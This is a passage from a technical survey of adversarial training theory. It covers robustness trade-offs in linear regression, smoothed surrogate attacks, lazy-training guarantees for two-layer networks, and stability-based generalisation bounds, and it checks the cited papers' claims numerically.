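The true weights have a clean risk of 1. At ε = 0.5, the most robust model has a clean risk 0.34 higher than the true weights and an adversarial risk 0.64 lower. Multiplying the true weights by 0.9 gives a clean risk of 1.1 and an adversarial risk of 5.51, which achieves four-fifths of the reduction in adversarial risk with less than a third of the increase in clean risk.

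More data cannot remove this trade-off, because adversarial training and ordinary least squares converge to different weights. Javanmard and colleagues trace the curve of best possible trade-offs between standard and adversarial risk. No linear model can beat this curve, whatever the algorithm or the amount of data.

Scetbon and Dohmatob show that without noise, the true weights remain exactly optimal up to a certain attack strength, because the kink at θ₀ keeps the minimum there. For uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, that strength is 0.798, and the null model becomes optimal at 1.253. With noise, even a very weak attack shifts the optimum towards zero.

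### Smoothing the attack

Gradient descent with a fixed step size cannot converge near the kink. In the example with ε = 3, the attack term contributes a gradient of length 15.9 pointing away from zero, and the clean risk contributes one of length 6.3. The total gradient has a length of at least 9.5 however close the weights are to zero, so every step overshoots and the loss keeps fluctuating.

The remedy is a surrogate attack, which weakens the exact attack wherever the loss is insensitive to the input. Let g be the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to x. The surrogate attack is the exact attack multiplied by

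g / √(g² + ξ²)

where ξ is a small positive constant. For a linear model, g = 2|r|‖θ‖, so the attack fades out near θ = 0 and on examples that the model fits almost exactly. With ξ = 0.05 and a residual of 1, a model with weights of length 1 faces 99.97% of the full attack, while a model with weights of length 0.01 faces 37%.

Weakening the attack on well-fitted examples matters because the average training loss has a kink at every θ that fits some training example exactly, while the risk has no such kinks. These kinks are small. In the example with ε = 0.5 and 1,000 training examples, a typical kink near the best model changes the gradient by about 0.016, whereas crossing zero in a straight line changes the slope by 5.3.

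A smaller ξ makes the surrogate attack more accurate but slows training. The gradient of the surrogate loss can change at a rate proportional to 1/ξ, so the step size must be proportional to ξ and the number of steps proportional to 1/ξ.

To demonstrate the need for smoothing, Xing and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples from this model at ε = 3. The loss fluctuated throughout with the exact attack, but fell steadily with ξ = 0.05. However, ε = 3 is far above the threshold of 1.195, so the best linear model is the null model, which always predicts zero, and the minimum lies on the kink. With the surrogate attack, training settles where the weights have a length of about 0.003, roughly a thousandth of the true length. The experiment shows that smoothing stabilises training, but the trained model is useless because it is so close to the null model.

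A separate simulation covers attack strengths up to 0.5, where the best model is useful and away from zero. With ξ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, the adversarial risk came close to the minimum over 100 repetitions. Xing and colleagues do not report results with the exact attack for comparison, so the simulation doesn't show that smoothing was necessary there.

Ribeiro and colleagues note that adversarial training of a linear model is a convex problem, so standard convex solvers can also handle the kinks. The kinks are a problem for plain gradient descent, which practitioners use on networks.

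### A guarantee for the trained model

Theorem 2 of Xing and colleagues says that adversarial training with the surrogate attack is consistent, provided that

d log n / √n → 0

and the starting weights are not too large. With probability tending to 1, the surrogate loss falls at every step, the trained weights approach those of the most robust model, and the excess adversarial risk divided by v² tends to zero. The condition is stricter than having more examples than dimensions. For d = 10, bringing the ratio down to 0.1 takes about 2 million examples.

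The proof compares training with an idealised descent on the population risk:

1. For one fixed θ, the average gradient over n examples is close to its expectation. To cover all relevant θ at once, the proof places a fine grid over them and bounds the error at every grid point. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, which raises the error to about d√(log n / n). This is where the condition on d and n comes from.
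2. The surrogate attack is not the worst attack, so Danskin's theorem does not apply, and the gradient that training uses is not exactly the gradient of the surrogate loss. The proof therefore introduces a smooth convex function that approximates the adversarial risk, and shows that its gradient differs from the training gradient by a fraction of order ξ.
3. With a step size proportional to ξ, each step lowers this function, apart from small errors.
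4. By convexity, the average excess over T steps is at most a constant times 1/(ξT) + ξ + the gradient error. All three terms vanish if ξ tends to zero slowly enough and T grows faster than 1/ξ.

The theorem sets ξ = v²d log n/√n and T = v² log log n/ξ. The table gives their values for the example with d = 10 and v² = 11.

| Training examples | ξ | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 0.9 |
| 1 million | 1.5 | 19 |
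| 100 million | 0.20 | 158 |
| 2.2 billion | 0.05 | 675 |

With 1,000 examples, the prescribed amount of training is less than one step. The prescribed ξ of 24 would also cut the attack on a typical example to about a fifth of its strength at the true weights. The simulation with 1,000 examples used ξ = 0.05, a value the formula gives only at about 2.2 billion examples. This does not contradict the result, which Xing and colleagues say holds for a wide range of settings. But the theorem gives no rate of convergence and leaves the constant in the step size unspecified, so practitioners cannot use it to choose ξ or to determine how much data is enough.

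### Why L∞ attacks are harder

Under an L∞ attack, the L1 norm of the weights replaces their L2 norm in the risk formula. The L1 norm has a kink wherever any weight is zero, so the risk has kinks along d hyperplanes instead of only at the origin. Gradient descent can reach one of these hyperplanes while most of the weights are still far from zero.

By the same argument as before, the threshold for the null model becomes the largest absolute entry of Σθ₀ divided by cv, which is 0.378 in the example. An attacker who moves all ten inputs by 0.378 produces a perturbation of L2 length 1.195, which matches the L2 threshold because the true weights are all equal.

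For L∞ attacks, the surrogate shrinks each coordinate of the attack separately, multiplying coordinate i by |gᵢ|/(|gᵢ| + ξ), where gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to input i. When the weight is spread over many inputs, each gᵢ is small even if the whole gradient is not. Suppose a model gives each of 3,072 inputs a weight of 1/3,072, and the residual is 0.5, so each gᵢ equals the weight. With ξ = 0.001, the L2 surrogate keeps 99.8% of the attack, but the L∞ surrogate keeps only 25%.

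To avoid this, ξ has to be much smaller than 1/d. Keeping 90% of the L∞ attack in this case requires a ξ of about 0.000036. The step size has to shrink along with ξ, so training takes correspondingly longer.

### Stopping ordinary training early

Gradient descent can sometimes reach the most robust linear model without training on attacked inputs. With unlimited data, uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 and starting weights of zero, ordinary training with very small steps moves the weights in a straight line from zero to the true weights θ₀. Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that under an L2 attack the most robust model lies on that line, so stopping at the right time gives the exact optimum. In the example with ε = 0.5, the right time is when the weights reach 81% of θ₀. For correlated inputs, they show that in the noiseless setting the best stopping point has at most 1.69 times the lowest possible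 adversarial risk.

This fails for attacks of other shapes. Scetbon and Dohmatob construct a case with two uncorrelated inputs, true weights (1/√m, 1) and an attacker who can move the first input m times as far as the second. With m = 100 and an attack strength of 1, the attacker can shift the first input by up to 10 and the second by up to 0.1. The first input contributes little to the prediction but accounts for most of the attacker's effect on it, so a robust model should ignore that input. The model (0, 1) does so and has an adversarial risk of 0.036. Ordinary gradient descent increases both weights in proportion to their true values, and the best model on its path has a risk of 0.91, about 25 times as high. The ratio between the two risks becomes arbitrarily large as m grows.

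Rescaling the inputs to suit the attack repairs this example. Adversarial training needs no such adjustment, since the attack already enters its loss.

### Networks that behave like linear models

Xing and colleagues extend the result to networks with one hidden layer of h units:

f(x) = (1/√h) Σ aⱼφ(xᵀθⱼ)

Training changes the incoming weights θⱼ and leaves the outgoing weights aⱼ fixed. The data still come from the linear model. The analysis relies on lazy training, where the weights of a very wide network barely move from their starting values, so the network behaves almost like a linear model.

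Theorem 3 covers smooth activation functions φ with φ(0) = 0 and a non-zero slope at zero, such as tanh. The initial weights are random and tiny, and their scale decreases with h. If the network is wide enough and ξ is suitably chosen, the network's adversarial risk converges to the minimum achievable by a linear model.

The linear result carries over to the network because the hidden units need only small incoming weights, and φ(z) is almost equal to φ′(0)z near zero. The whole network therefore approximately computes βᵀx, where β is φ′(0)/√h times the sum of the aⱼθⱼ. Each of the h units needs weights of length only about ‖θ₀‖/√h to produce the required β. With 10,000 tanh units, outgoing weights of ±1 and ‖θ₀‖ = √10, that length is 0.032, and tanh(0.032) differs from 0.032 by about 0.03%. The proof bounds how far the nonlinear network, started from small random weights, can drift from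 a linear network started at zero.

The guarantee requires √h to be much larger than vd log n. In the ten-dimensional example with 1,000 training examples, h must be far above 52,000. The prescribed ξ also shrinks more slowly than in the linear case. With 100 million examples, ξ is still 5.9 for an infinitely wide network, compared with 0.20 for the linear model.

Theorem 4 gives the same conclusion for ReLU networks that start at zero and have no bias terms. ReLU has a kink at zero, so a straight line cannot approximate it there. But units with positive and negative outgoing weights learn opposite directions, and since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, together they compute a linear function. For the two groups to balance, the sum of squared outgoing weights must be the same in each. The proof also assumes that the training inputs come in pairs, x and −x, which random data satisfy only on average.

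In simulations with 3 inputs, 100 examples and 50 hidden units, the adversarial risk of linear, sigmoid and ReLU networks fell at the same speed and came close to the linear minimum. The sigmoid and ReLU networks ended slightly higher. These networks were much narrower than the theorem requires, so the linear approximation seems to hold at smaller widths than the proof guarantees.

Both theorems compare the network with the best linear model. They do not rule out a nonlinear network with lower adversarial risk, and they do not cover data that a linear model cannot fit.

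### Lazy training from larger starting weights

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*. They study two-layer ReLU classifiers with h hidden units and Gaussian starting weights of variance 1, and consider every network in which each hidden unit's weights have moved by at most a constant divided by √h. A single gradient step of length about 1/√d on a d-dimensional input of length 1 is enough to flip the predicted class. With high probability, attacks of this size, up to logarithmic factors, make every such network wrong on at least 90% of inputs. This holds for any training method that keeps the weights within that distance, including adversarial training.

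Lazy training leaves a wide random ReLU network sensitive to small changes in its input, because it moves the weights too little from their initial values. A random linear function has a similar sensitivity. If w has d independent Gaussian entries of variance 1 and x has length 1, then wᵀx is typically around 1, because the random contributions largely cancel. But w has length about √d, so moving x against w by a few multiples of 1/√d changes the sign of wᵀx.

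The theorem requires the width to lie between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24). If that constant is 1, no width qualifies until d reaches about 3 million, so we can conclude little about ordinary images from the proof alone. The experiments are better evidence. Wang and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using images with up to 784 pixels. For adversarially trained networks with 1,000 hidden units, accuracy under attack dropped sharply once the perturbation exceeded about 5/√d. At 784 pixels and a perturbation of 0.2, networks became fully robust to PGD once their weights could move slightly more than 25/√h from their initial values.

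The two results do not conflict, because the starting weights differ. The networks of Xing and colleagues start close to zero, so an attacker has almost no random function to exploit, and the networks' sensitivity to the input comes from what they learn. The proof of the negative result depends on large random starting weights whose effect on the output remains after training, so *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* goes too far in taking the result as a sign that robustness may be incompatible with lazy training in general.

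The most robust linear model may still not be very robust. In the Gaussian example, inputs have length about √d, so an attack of fixed strength ε changes an input by about ε/√d of its length, the same scale as in the theorem of Wang and colleagues. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can flip the sign of any linear model's prediction on 38% of inputs, because θᵀx/‖θ‖ is a standard Gaussian variable, which lies within 0.5 of zero 38% of the time.

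Lazy training can achieve good robustness when the initial random function is suppressed. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (Li and Telgarsky, 2023) does this by multiplying the network's output by a factor that shrinks as the number of training examples grows. It proves that adversarial training with early stopping then approaches the lowest adversarial risk of any classifier, linear or not, on general data. The proof assumes that the attacker always finds the worst perturbation. It also requires the width to grow more slowly than the number of examples, because the bound on the generalisation gap under attack increases with width.

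Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, study an idealised lazy network whose output is the difference between two initially identical halves, so it starts at zero. Under ordinary training with early stopping, the network's worst-case error under attack shrinks at the best rate any method can achieve for functions of a given smoothness. That rate has one term that falls with the number of examples and another that depends only on the attack strength, so more data cannot remove the second. If training continues until the network fits noisy labels exactly, the adversarial risk diverges. Hou and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Fu and Wang that prolonged adversarial training eventually makes lazy networks less robust.

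Outside the lazy regime, proofs can no longer use the linear approximation and rely on stronger assumptions about the data. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that, for a two-layer network on structured data, ordinary training converges to a non-robust solution while adversarial training leads to a robust one.

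## How does a non-smooth loss worsen the generalisation bound?

Stability analysis bounds how much a trained model can change when one training example changes. If that change is always small, the model can't have memorised any single example, so its training loss should be close to its loss on new data. This approach doesn't need a formula for the weights that gradient descent returns, which nobody has outside linear regression and lazy networks. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes stability as probably the only widely used way to derive generalisation bounds besides uniform convergence.

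### Why stability bounds the gap

A training method is uniformly stable with constant u if, whenever two training sets differ in one example, the expected losses of the two trained models on any given example differ by at most u. The expectation covers the random choices made during training. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, give a short proof that the expected generalisation gap is then at most u:

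1. Draw a training set S = (z₁, …, zₙ) and a spare example zᵢ′ for each position i. Let Sᵢ be the training set with zᵢ′ in place of zᵢ.
2. The expected training loss at position i is the expected loss on zᵢ of the model trained on S. Since zᵢ and zᵢ′ come from the same distribution, we can swap their roles. The expected training loss is therefore also the expected loss on zᵢ′ of the model trained on Sᵢ.
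3. The risk is the expected loss on zᵢ′ of the model trained on S, because that model has never seen zᵢ′.
4. Steps 2 and 3 describe two models tested on the same example, and their training sets differ in one place. Their expected losses differ by at most u, and averaging over i gives the result.

The proof works for any loss, so it covers the adversarial loss. But it bounds only the generalisation gap, which can be small even for a bad model.

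### The bound for smooth convex losses

Hardt and colleagues apply this to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from one randomly chosen training example instead of the average over all of them. They assume that the loss changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move, and that it is convex and smooth in the parameters, with smoothness constant β.

Now run SGD on two training sets that differ in one example, with the same starting weights and the same random choices. At each step of size α, one of two things happens:

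- With probability 1 − 1/n, the step uses an example that both sets share. If α is at most 2/β, the step cannot push the two runs apart. For the loss βw²/2, for instance, a step multiplies w by 1 − αβ, which lies between −1 and 1, so the distance between the runs cannot grow.
- With probability 1/n, the step uses the example that differs. Each gradient has length at most L, so the distance grows by at most 2αL.

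After T steps the expected distance between the two sets of weights is at most 2αLT/n. The losses differ by at most L times that distance, so

expected gap ≤ 2L²αT/n

If the step size varies, the sum of the step sizes replaces αT. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, and for a fixed amount of training it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A version exists for non-convex losses, but the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls it much weaker.

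### The √T term

The first case above fails when the loss has a kink. With the loss |w| and a step size of 1, two runs at w = 0.1 and w = −0.1 have slopes of +1 and −1, so one step moves them to −0.9 and 0.9 and increases the distance between them from 0.2 to 1.8. The next step returns them to where they started, but with many weights, each jump can point in a new direction, and the jumps add up.

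Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, worked out how fast. Let δ be the distance between the runs before a step on a shared example, and g and g′ the two gradients. Convexity ensures that the difference between the gradients never has a negative inner product with the difference between the weights. The squared distance after the step is therefore at most

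δ² + α²‖g − g′‖² ≤ δ² + 4α²L²

The squared distance grows by at most a constant per step, so the distance grows no faster than 2αL√T. Including the differing example makes the bound 4αL(√T + T/n), whereas the smooth case had only the T/n term. Bassily and colleagues also construct losses for which the distance reaches this order when the number of parameters is at least the smaller of T and 1/α², so a better proof could not remove the √T term in high dimensions.

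The usual step size for a single pass through the data is 1/√n. With T = n, the new term α√T equals 1 regardless of n, so the bound is useless. Taking more and smaller steps solves this in principle, since n² steps of size n^(−3/2) reduce both terms to 1/√n. For 50,000 examples, that means 50,000 passes through the data with a step size of about 0.00000009, whereas the robust overfitting experiments of Rice's team used 200 passes.

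### A smooth clean loss with unstable adversarial training

Taking the worst case over attacks preserves the constant L and convexity in the parameters, but it can introduce kinks. The upper bound of Bassily and colleagues therefore applies directly to adversarial training with a convex clean loss. In *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, Xing, Song and Cheng (2021) asked whether the √T term is necessary when the clean loss has no kinks.

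They prove that it can be, by constructing a differentiable, convex clean loss and two training sets. All the examples in the first set are identical, and training starts at a minimum and stays there. The second set contains one odd example, which pushes D of the weights slightly upwards together. On the next ordinary example, the attacker picks one of D equally good inputs to alter, and the training step moves the corresponding weight. The next attack alters a different input, so each step is at right angles to the ones before, and the weights end up a distance of order α√T from those in the first run. For SGD, the term has an extra factor of T/n during the first pass, because the two runs are identical until one draws the odd example.

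The instability comes from ties between equally damaging attacks, which Danskin's theorem excludes. Xing and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is less stable than ordinary training, and propose adding random noise to the weights and inputs as a remedy.

Their example is extreme, however, because it requires the gradient of the clean loss to rise from zero to a length of about 1 while the weights move by less than α/√D. This makes β larger than √D/α, so once D exceeds 4 the step size is above the smooth bound's limit of 2/β. The theorem shows that kinks created by an attack can cause as much instability as kinks in the loss itself, but not that an attack can remove a guarantee Hardt and colleagues gave for the clean loss at the same step size.

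### Approximate smoothness

Xiao and colleagues object that this bound ignores the attack strength ε. As ε goes to zero, adversarial training turns into ordinary training, whose bound has no √T term, but this bound stays the same. They replace it with one that depends on ε.

Their starting point is that the kinks in an adversarial loss have a limited size. Suppose the clean loss is smooth in the parameters with constant β, and that moving the input by a distance t changes the gradient with respect to the parameters by at most L_z·t. Compare the adversarial loss at two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂. The worst perturbations may differ, but both attacked inputs lie within ε of the original, so they are at most 2ε apart. Changing the weights alters the gradient by at most β‖θ₁ − θ₂‖, and changing the input alters it by at most 2L_zε. Altogether, the gradient changes by at most

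β‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + η, with η = 2L_zε

Xiao and colleagues call this property η-approximate smoothness. The constant η limits how far the gradient can jump at a kink. In the one-dimensional logistic example from the introduction, the slope at θ = 0 jumped from 0.2 to 0.8 when ε was 0.6. The gradient there changes with the input at a rate of 1/2, so the formula gives a jump of at most 2 × 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.6, which equals the actual jump.

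The rest of the proof follows Hardt and colleagues. A step on a shared example can now push the two runs apart by αη, if α is at most 1/β. A step on the differing example still adds at most 2αL. Summing over T steps and multiplying by L gives

expected gap ≤ L(η + 2L/n)αT

Setting ε = 0 recovers the smooth bound. For any other ε, the first term stays the same however large n is.

For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000, ε = 8/255 and L = L_z = 1, η is 0.0627 and the sampling term 2L/n is 0.00004, so the attack term is 1,569 times larger. L_z may be larger than 1, because an L∞ attack on 3,072 colour values can move an image 55 times as far in L2 distance as in L∞ distance. If the gradient changes at a rate of 1 per unit of L2 distance, L_z can be as high as 55, and the ratio as high as 87,000.

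With these constants, we can compare the three bounds on the gap. The entries have to be multiplied by the step size.

| Steps | Passes through the data | Smooth loss (Hardt and colleagues) | Any convex loss (Bassily and colleagues) | Approximately smooth loss (Xiao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 127 | 63 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 2 | 898 | 3,139 |
| 10 million | 200 | 400 | 13,449 | 627,851 |

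Of the last two bounds, the one that depends on ε is smaller only for about the first 4,000 steps, or 8% of one pass. After 200 passes, it is 47 times larger than the bound it was meant to improve on. Both bounds hold for the adversarial loss, so the generalisation gap must stay below the smaller one, which after the crossover does not depend on ε. The crossover comes at about 4/ε² steps, so the ε-dependent bound stays smaller for longer when the attack is weak.

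Xiao and colleagues also prove that the distance between the weights can reach order ηα√T + LαT/n. The attack term grows with √T in this lower bound and with T in the upper bound, which leaves a wide gap between the two.

The bound also depends on whether the loss is convex. For non-convex losses and a step size that falls as 1/t, the corresponding bound has a main term of LηT/β, which exceeds 1 after 16 steps with L = β = 1 and the same η. A different non-convex bound, from Xing and colleagues, vanishes only if training stops long before completing one pass over the data.

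By contrast, the gap is at most Lη/γ + 2L²/(γn) for any length of training if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least γ everywhere. Adding a squared penalty on the weights makes a convex loss strongly convex. The result therefore fits an observation by Rice's team that penalising the weights heavily stopped their networks from overfitting, although those networks were also less robust.

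### When to stop training

For SGD with a fixed step size on a convex loss, a standard result bounds the optimisation error by D²/(αT) + L²α, where D is now the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. Adding the bound on the gap gives a bound on the excess adversarial risk:

LηαT + 2L²αT/n + D²/(αT) + L²α

The first two terms grow with T and the third shrinks. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the best stopping time,

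T* = D / (α√(Lη + 2L²/n))

at which the bound equals 2D√(Lη + 2L²/n) + L²α.

With the CIFAR-10 constants, D = 1 and α = 0.01, the bound is lowest after 399 steps, compared with 15,811 for ordinary training. Ignoring the small last term, its minimum is 0.501, compared with 0.013 for ordinary training. It would still be 0.501 with infinitely many examples. Since η dominates, the best stopping time is roughly proportional to 1/√ε, so making the attack four times as strong halves the stopping time. Nobody knows D, L or L_z in practice, and Xiao and colleagues recommend using held-out data to decide when to stop, as Rice's team did.

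They also study weight averaging, which returns the average of the weights over the whole run instead of the final weights. An early gradient step affects almost all the weights being averaged and a late one affects very few, so each step counts half on average. This halves the bound on the gap and leaves the bound on the optimisation error unchanged. With the best stopping time for the averaged weights, the bound in the example falls from 0.501 to 0.354. The same halving occurs at ε = 0, so the theorem doesn't explain why averaging would help adversarial training in particular.

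A third technique is a cyclic step size, which rises steadily from zero to a peak and then falls back to zero. With a peak of 2α, the step sizes add up to the same total as they would with a fixed step size of α, and the bound on the gap is the same. In this theory, a cyclic schedule helps only if it lets training finish in fewer steps.

### Experiments on image networks

To compare the theory with practice, Xiao and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN against L∞ attacks computed with PGD, and trained a released ImageNet model for 50 more epochs. Robust overfitting appeared on all four datasets.

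On the three smaller datasets, they cut the step size tenfold after epochs 100 and 150, as Rice's team had done. Accuracy under attack on the test images began to fall at around epoch 100. This timing fits the theory poorly, because the bound on the gap grows with the sum of the step sizes, and so grows ten times more slowly just when the overfitting starts. About 95% of the sum has built up by then.

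Xiao and colleagues then repeated the training with a fixed step size of 0.01, which is closer to the setting of their theorem, and attack strengths from 2/255 to 10/255. Accuracy under attack on the test images fell faster when the attack was stronger, as the bound suggests. This agrees with the results of Wei and colleagues on CIFAR-10. The fall looked close to linear in T at ε = 2/255 and closer to √T for strong attacks. Xiao and colleagues do not explain this difference. Taking the smaller of the two upper bounds would produce a similar pattern, because the linear bound applies for longer when ε is small. But with L = L_z = 1, the switch at ε = 2/255 would come after little more than one pass, much too early to explain curves that cover a whole training run. The experiments have no error bars.

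### Bounds that depend on the data

Uniform stability considers the worst possible pair of training sets, so its bounds cannot distinguish easy data from hard data. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, use on-average stability instead, which averages over random training sets and a random replacement example. This is still enough to bound the expected gap. For convex losses, a fixed step size and at most one pass through the data, their bound is

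ηαLT + (2αLT/n)(2.41σ + 2√(ηL)) + 4L√(αrT)/n

Here σ² is an upper bound on the variance of the gradient across examples, and r is the excess adversarial risk of the starting weights, so a good starting point makes r small. Both σ² and r depend on the data distribution.

The attack term is the same as before, so the refinement affects only the terms divided by n. With the earlier constants, σ = r = 1, α = 0.01 and one full pass, the attack term is 31.37 and the other terms add 0.06. The total is slightly above the 31.39 from Xiao and colleagues' formula, but it would fall below that value if σ were small enough.

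The non-convex version depends more on the data. It includes the curvature of the loss at the starting weights, and it shrinks when the final model's adversarial risk is low. Wang and colleagues use it to interpret experiments with poisoned data, where someone has altered the images to sabotage adversarial training. They trained networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images poisoned in the same way. Several kinds of poisoning reduced the robust generalisation gap. On CIFAR-100, stronger poisoning reduced both the gap and the accuracy under attack. The formula of Xiao and colleagues gives the same value with or without the poison if its constants hold for all possible inputs.

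### Training spread over several machines

Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, extend the convex analysis to K agents that each hold N training examples. After every gradient step, each agent averages its weights with those of its neighbours in a network. The proof uses a version of on-average stability from Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, which tracks the weights instead of the loss. In the notation used above, every agent's expected gap is at most

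2L(L_zε + L/(KN))αT

This is the bound of Xiao and colleagues with n = KN. Adding agents shrinks the sampling term and leaves the attack term alone.

Hosseini and colleagues simulated logistic regression with 10 agents, 10 examples each and 200 input dimensions. Over 15 trials, the gap grew with both attack strength and the number of steps. It was smaller when all the agents were connected to each other than when they were isolated. The bound is the same for every network shape, so it cannot explain that difference.

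### Errors in computing the attack

All these proofs assume that the attacker finds the worst perturbation, which PGD may fail to do. Suppose the computed perturbation can differ from the worst one by up to Δε. The gradient in each run is then off by at most L_zΔε, so the two runs can move apart by an extra 2αL_zΔε per step. This changes ε to ε + Δε in the bound of Xiao and colleagues. Two permitted perturbations are never more than 2ε apart, so Δε is at most 2ε and the attack term can at most triple. Xing and colleagues add a similar term to their own bound and recommend computing attacks accurately.

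Training with no attack shows that that advice does not follow from the bound alone. The error Δε is then ε, so the formula doubles the attack term. But the weights come from ordinary SGD on a smooth loss, so the two runs end at most 2αLT/n apart. The adversarial loss changes by at most L times that distance, so the robust generalisation gap is at most 2L²αT/n, with no attack term. The gap is small because the adversarial loss can be equally high on the training and test sets.

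The experimental evidence on attack errors is also weak. Xing and colleagues trained linear regression models with exact attacks and with attacks corrupted by random noise. With the noise, the average gap rose from 0.085 to 0.088 at ε = 0.2 and from 0.063 to 0.068 at ε = 0.4. The standard deviation across the 100 repetitions was between 0.18 and 0.20, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

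An experiment on CIFAR-10 compared networks trained with single-step attacks to networks trained with five-step PGD. At similar training accuracy under attack, the generalisation gap could be much larger with the single-step attack. However, each network was tested with the same kind of attack it had trained on, and ε was varied to reach similar training accuracy. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the attack's accuracy from the effects of its strength and the difficulty of the test.

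### Can an upper bound explain overfitting?

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the term LηαT may explain robust overfitting, since longer training would do harm once this term dominated the others. But an upper bound can grow while the generalisation gap stays the same, so showing that the gap must grow would require a lower bound on it. The lower bounds of Xing and colleagues and of Xiao and colleagues apply to the distance between two sets of weights, and models with very different weights can have the same loss. Xiao and colleagues also choose a kinked loss directly in their proof, without deriving it from an attack on a smooth one.

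At least for linear classifiers whose weights stay within a fixed limit, the attack term in the stability bound reflects a weakness of the proof technique. The Rademacher bounds of Yin's team show that the robust generalisation gap for these classifiers shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, however long training lasts, but the stability bound keeps its attack term even with unlimited data.

Deep networks also do not meet the assumptions, because their losses are not convex, and networks with ReLU units are not smooth in the parameters even without an attack. Xiao and colleagues rely on results showing that very wide ReLU networks have a weaker form of smoothness. Xing and colleagues think a simple bound on the distance between weights is not useful for networks because networks have so many parameters, so they bound the change in the loss directly for a two-layer lazy network.

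*PRBench* (2025), a benchmark that compares robust training methods, still relies on approximate smoothness for its stability analysis. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) treats non-smoothness as a possible contributor to robust overfitting. Varying the smoothness of training while keeping the data and the attack fixed would test that idea more directly than deriving another upper bound.

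## Can smoothing the training procedure improve the guarantee?

The √T term and the attack term in the stability bounds both come from kinks in the adversarial loss, so training that avoids the kinks should have a better guarantee. Researchers have added noise to the weights and inputs, replaced the training loss with a smoother function, and softened the attack, as with the surrogate attack for linear regression. A small generalisation gap does not guarantee a low adversarial risk, so both matter when judging these methods.

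### Adding noise to the weights and inputs

In linear regression under an L2 attack, the adversarial loss has kinks only where the weights are all zero or where the model fits an example exactly. These places take up almost none of the weight space, so a small random displacement nearly always lands outside them. Xing and colleagues use this in a modified training step:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise to every weight and to every coordinate of the training input.
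2. Compute the attack on the noisy input against the noisy weights.
3. Compute the gradient at the noisy weights, but apply the step to the original weights.
4. If the weights have left a ball of fixed radius, move them back to its nearest point.

The loss |w| shows how this helps. Its slope jumps by 2 at zero. Suppose the noise has standard deviation τ and the noisy weight lands at least ρ from zero. Any weight on the other side of zero is then more than ρ from the noisy weight, so the slope changes by at most 2/ρ per unit of distance between them, as if the loss were smooth with constant 2/ρ. The density of the noise never exceeds 0.4/τ, so the probability P of landing within ρ of zero is at most 0.8ρ/τ. With τ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.001, P is at most 0.8%.

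Xing and colleagues prove a bound for linear regression, logistic regression and a smoothed hinge loss, all with Gaussian inputs. If the step size α is at most ρ divided by a constant (2 in the example), two runs whose training sets differ in one example end up an expected distance apart of order

α√T (√P + 1/√n) + αT (P + 1/n)

when the attacks are exact. For a single pass with α = 1/√n, the √T term without noise did not shrink with n. With noise and P below 1/n, every term is of order 1/√n, which is 0.0045 for 50,000 examples. The result holds for most random training sets, whereas uniform stability covers the worst pair.

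However, the limit on the step size makes a single pass unrealistic. In the one-weight example with τ = 0.1, bringing P down to 1/50,000 requires ρ = 0.0000025 and a step size of at most 0.00000125. Steps that small need about 3,600 passes through the data to add up to the same total length. This is still far fewer than the 50,000 passes the unsmoothed bound required. More noise would allow larger steps, but it can raise the final training loss by an amount of order Lτ.

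To test the method, Xing and colleagues simulated linear regression with d = 10, n = 1,000, true weights of 1/√10 each, noise variance 4 and ε = 2. They started the weights at zero and trained for 500 epochs. At each step, they made a rough estimate of the smoothness constant by dividing the change in the gradient by the distance the weights had moved.

| Standard deviation of added noise | Examples per step | Mean estimate | 99.9th percentile |
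|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 178.9 | 323.4 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 175.0 | 247.9 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 167.7 | 234.4 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 163.1 | 337.1 |

Noise of 0.02 reduced the mean by only 6% but reduced the extreme values, which matter most for stability, by 27%. With 10 examples per step instead of 100, the extreme values were as large as they were without noise.

As in the earlier simulation with ε = 3, the attack is so strong that the best linear model is the null model (the formula for Gaussian data gives an L2 threshold of 0.56). Training therefore starts at the optimum and stays near the kink. The simulation shows that noise makes the gradient less erratic around a kink, but it doesn't measure the generalisation gap or the adversarial risk of a useful model. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Xing and colleagues found that noise can reduce the generalisation gap.

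Noise also gives the best bound in a theoretical comparison for federated learning, where several clients train a shared model without pooling their data. In *How Does the Smoothness Approximation Method Facilitate Generalization for Federated Adversarial Learning?*, Ding, An and colleagues (2024) average the loss over random noise in the weights and get a bound that grows in proportion to T. Treating the loss as approximately smooth, as Xiao and colleagues do, leaves a term of order εT log T that more data cannot reduce.

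### The Moreau envelope

The Moreau envelope of a function F is a smoother function M, whose value at a point u is

M(u) = min over θ of [F(θ) + (p/2)‖θ − u‖²]

for some constant p > 0. To compute M(u), we look for a nearby point where F is lower and pay a quadratic price for the distance. A large p makes distance expensive and keeps M close to F, while a small p makes M smoother.

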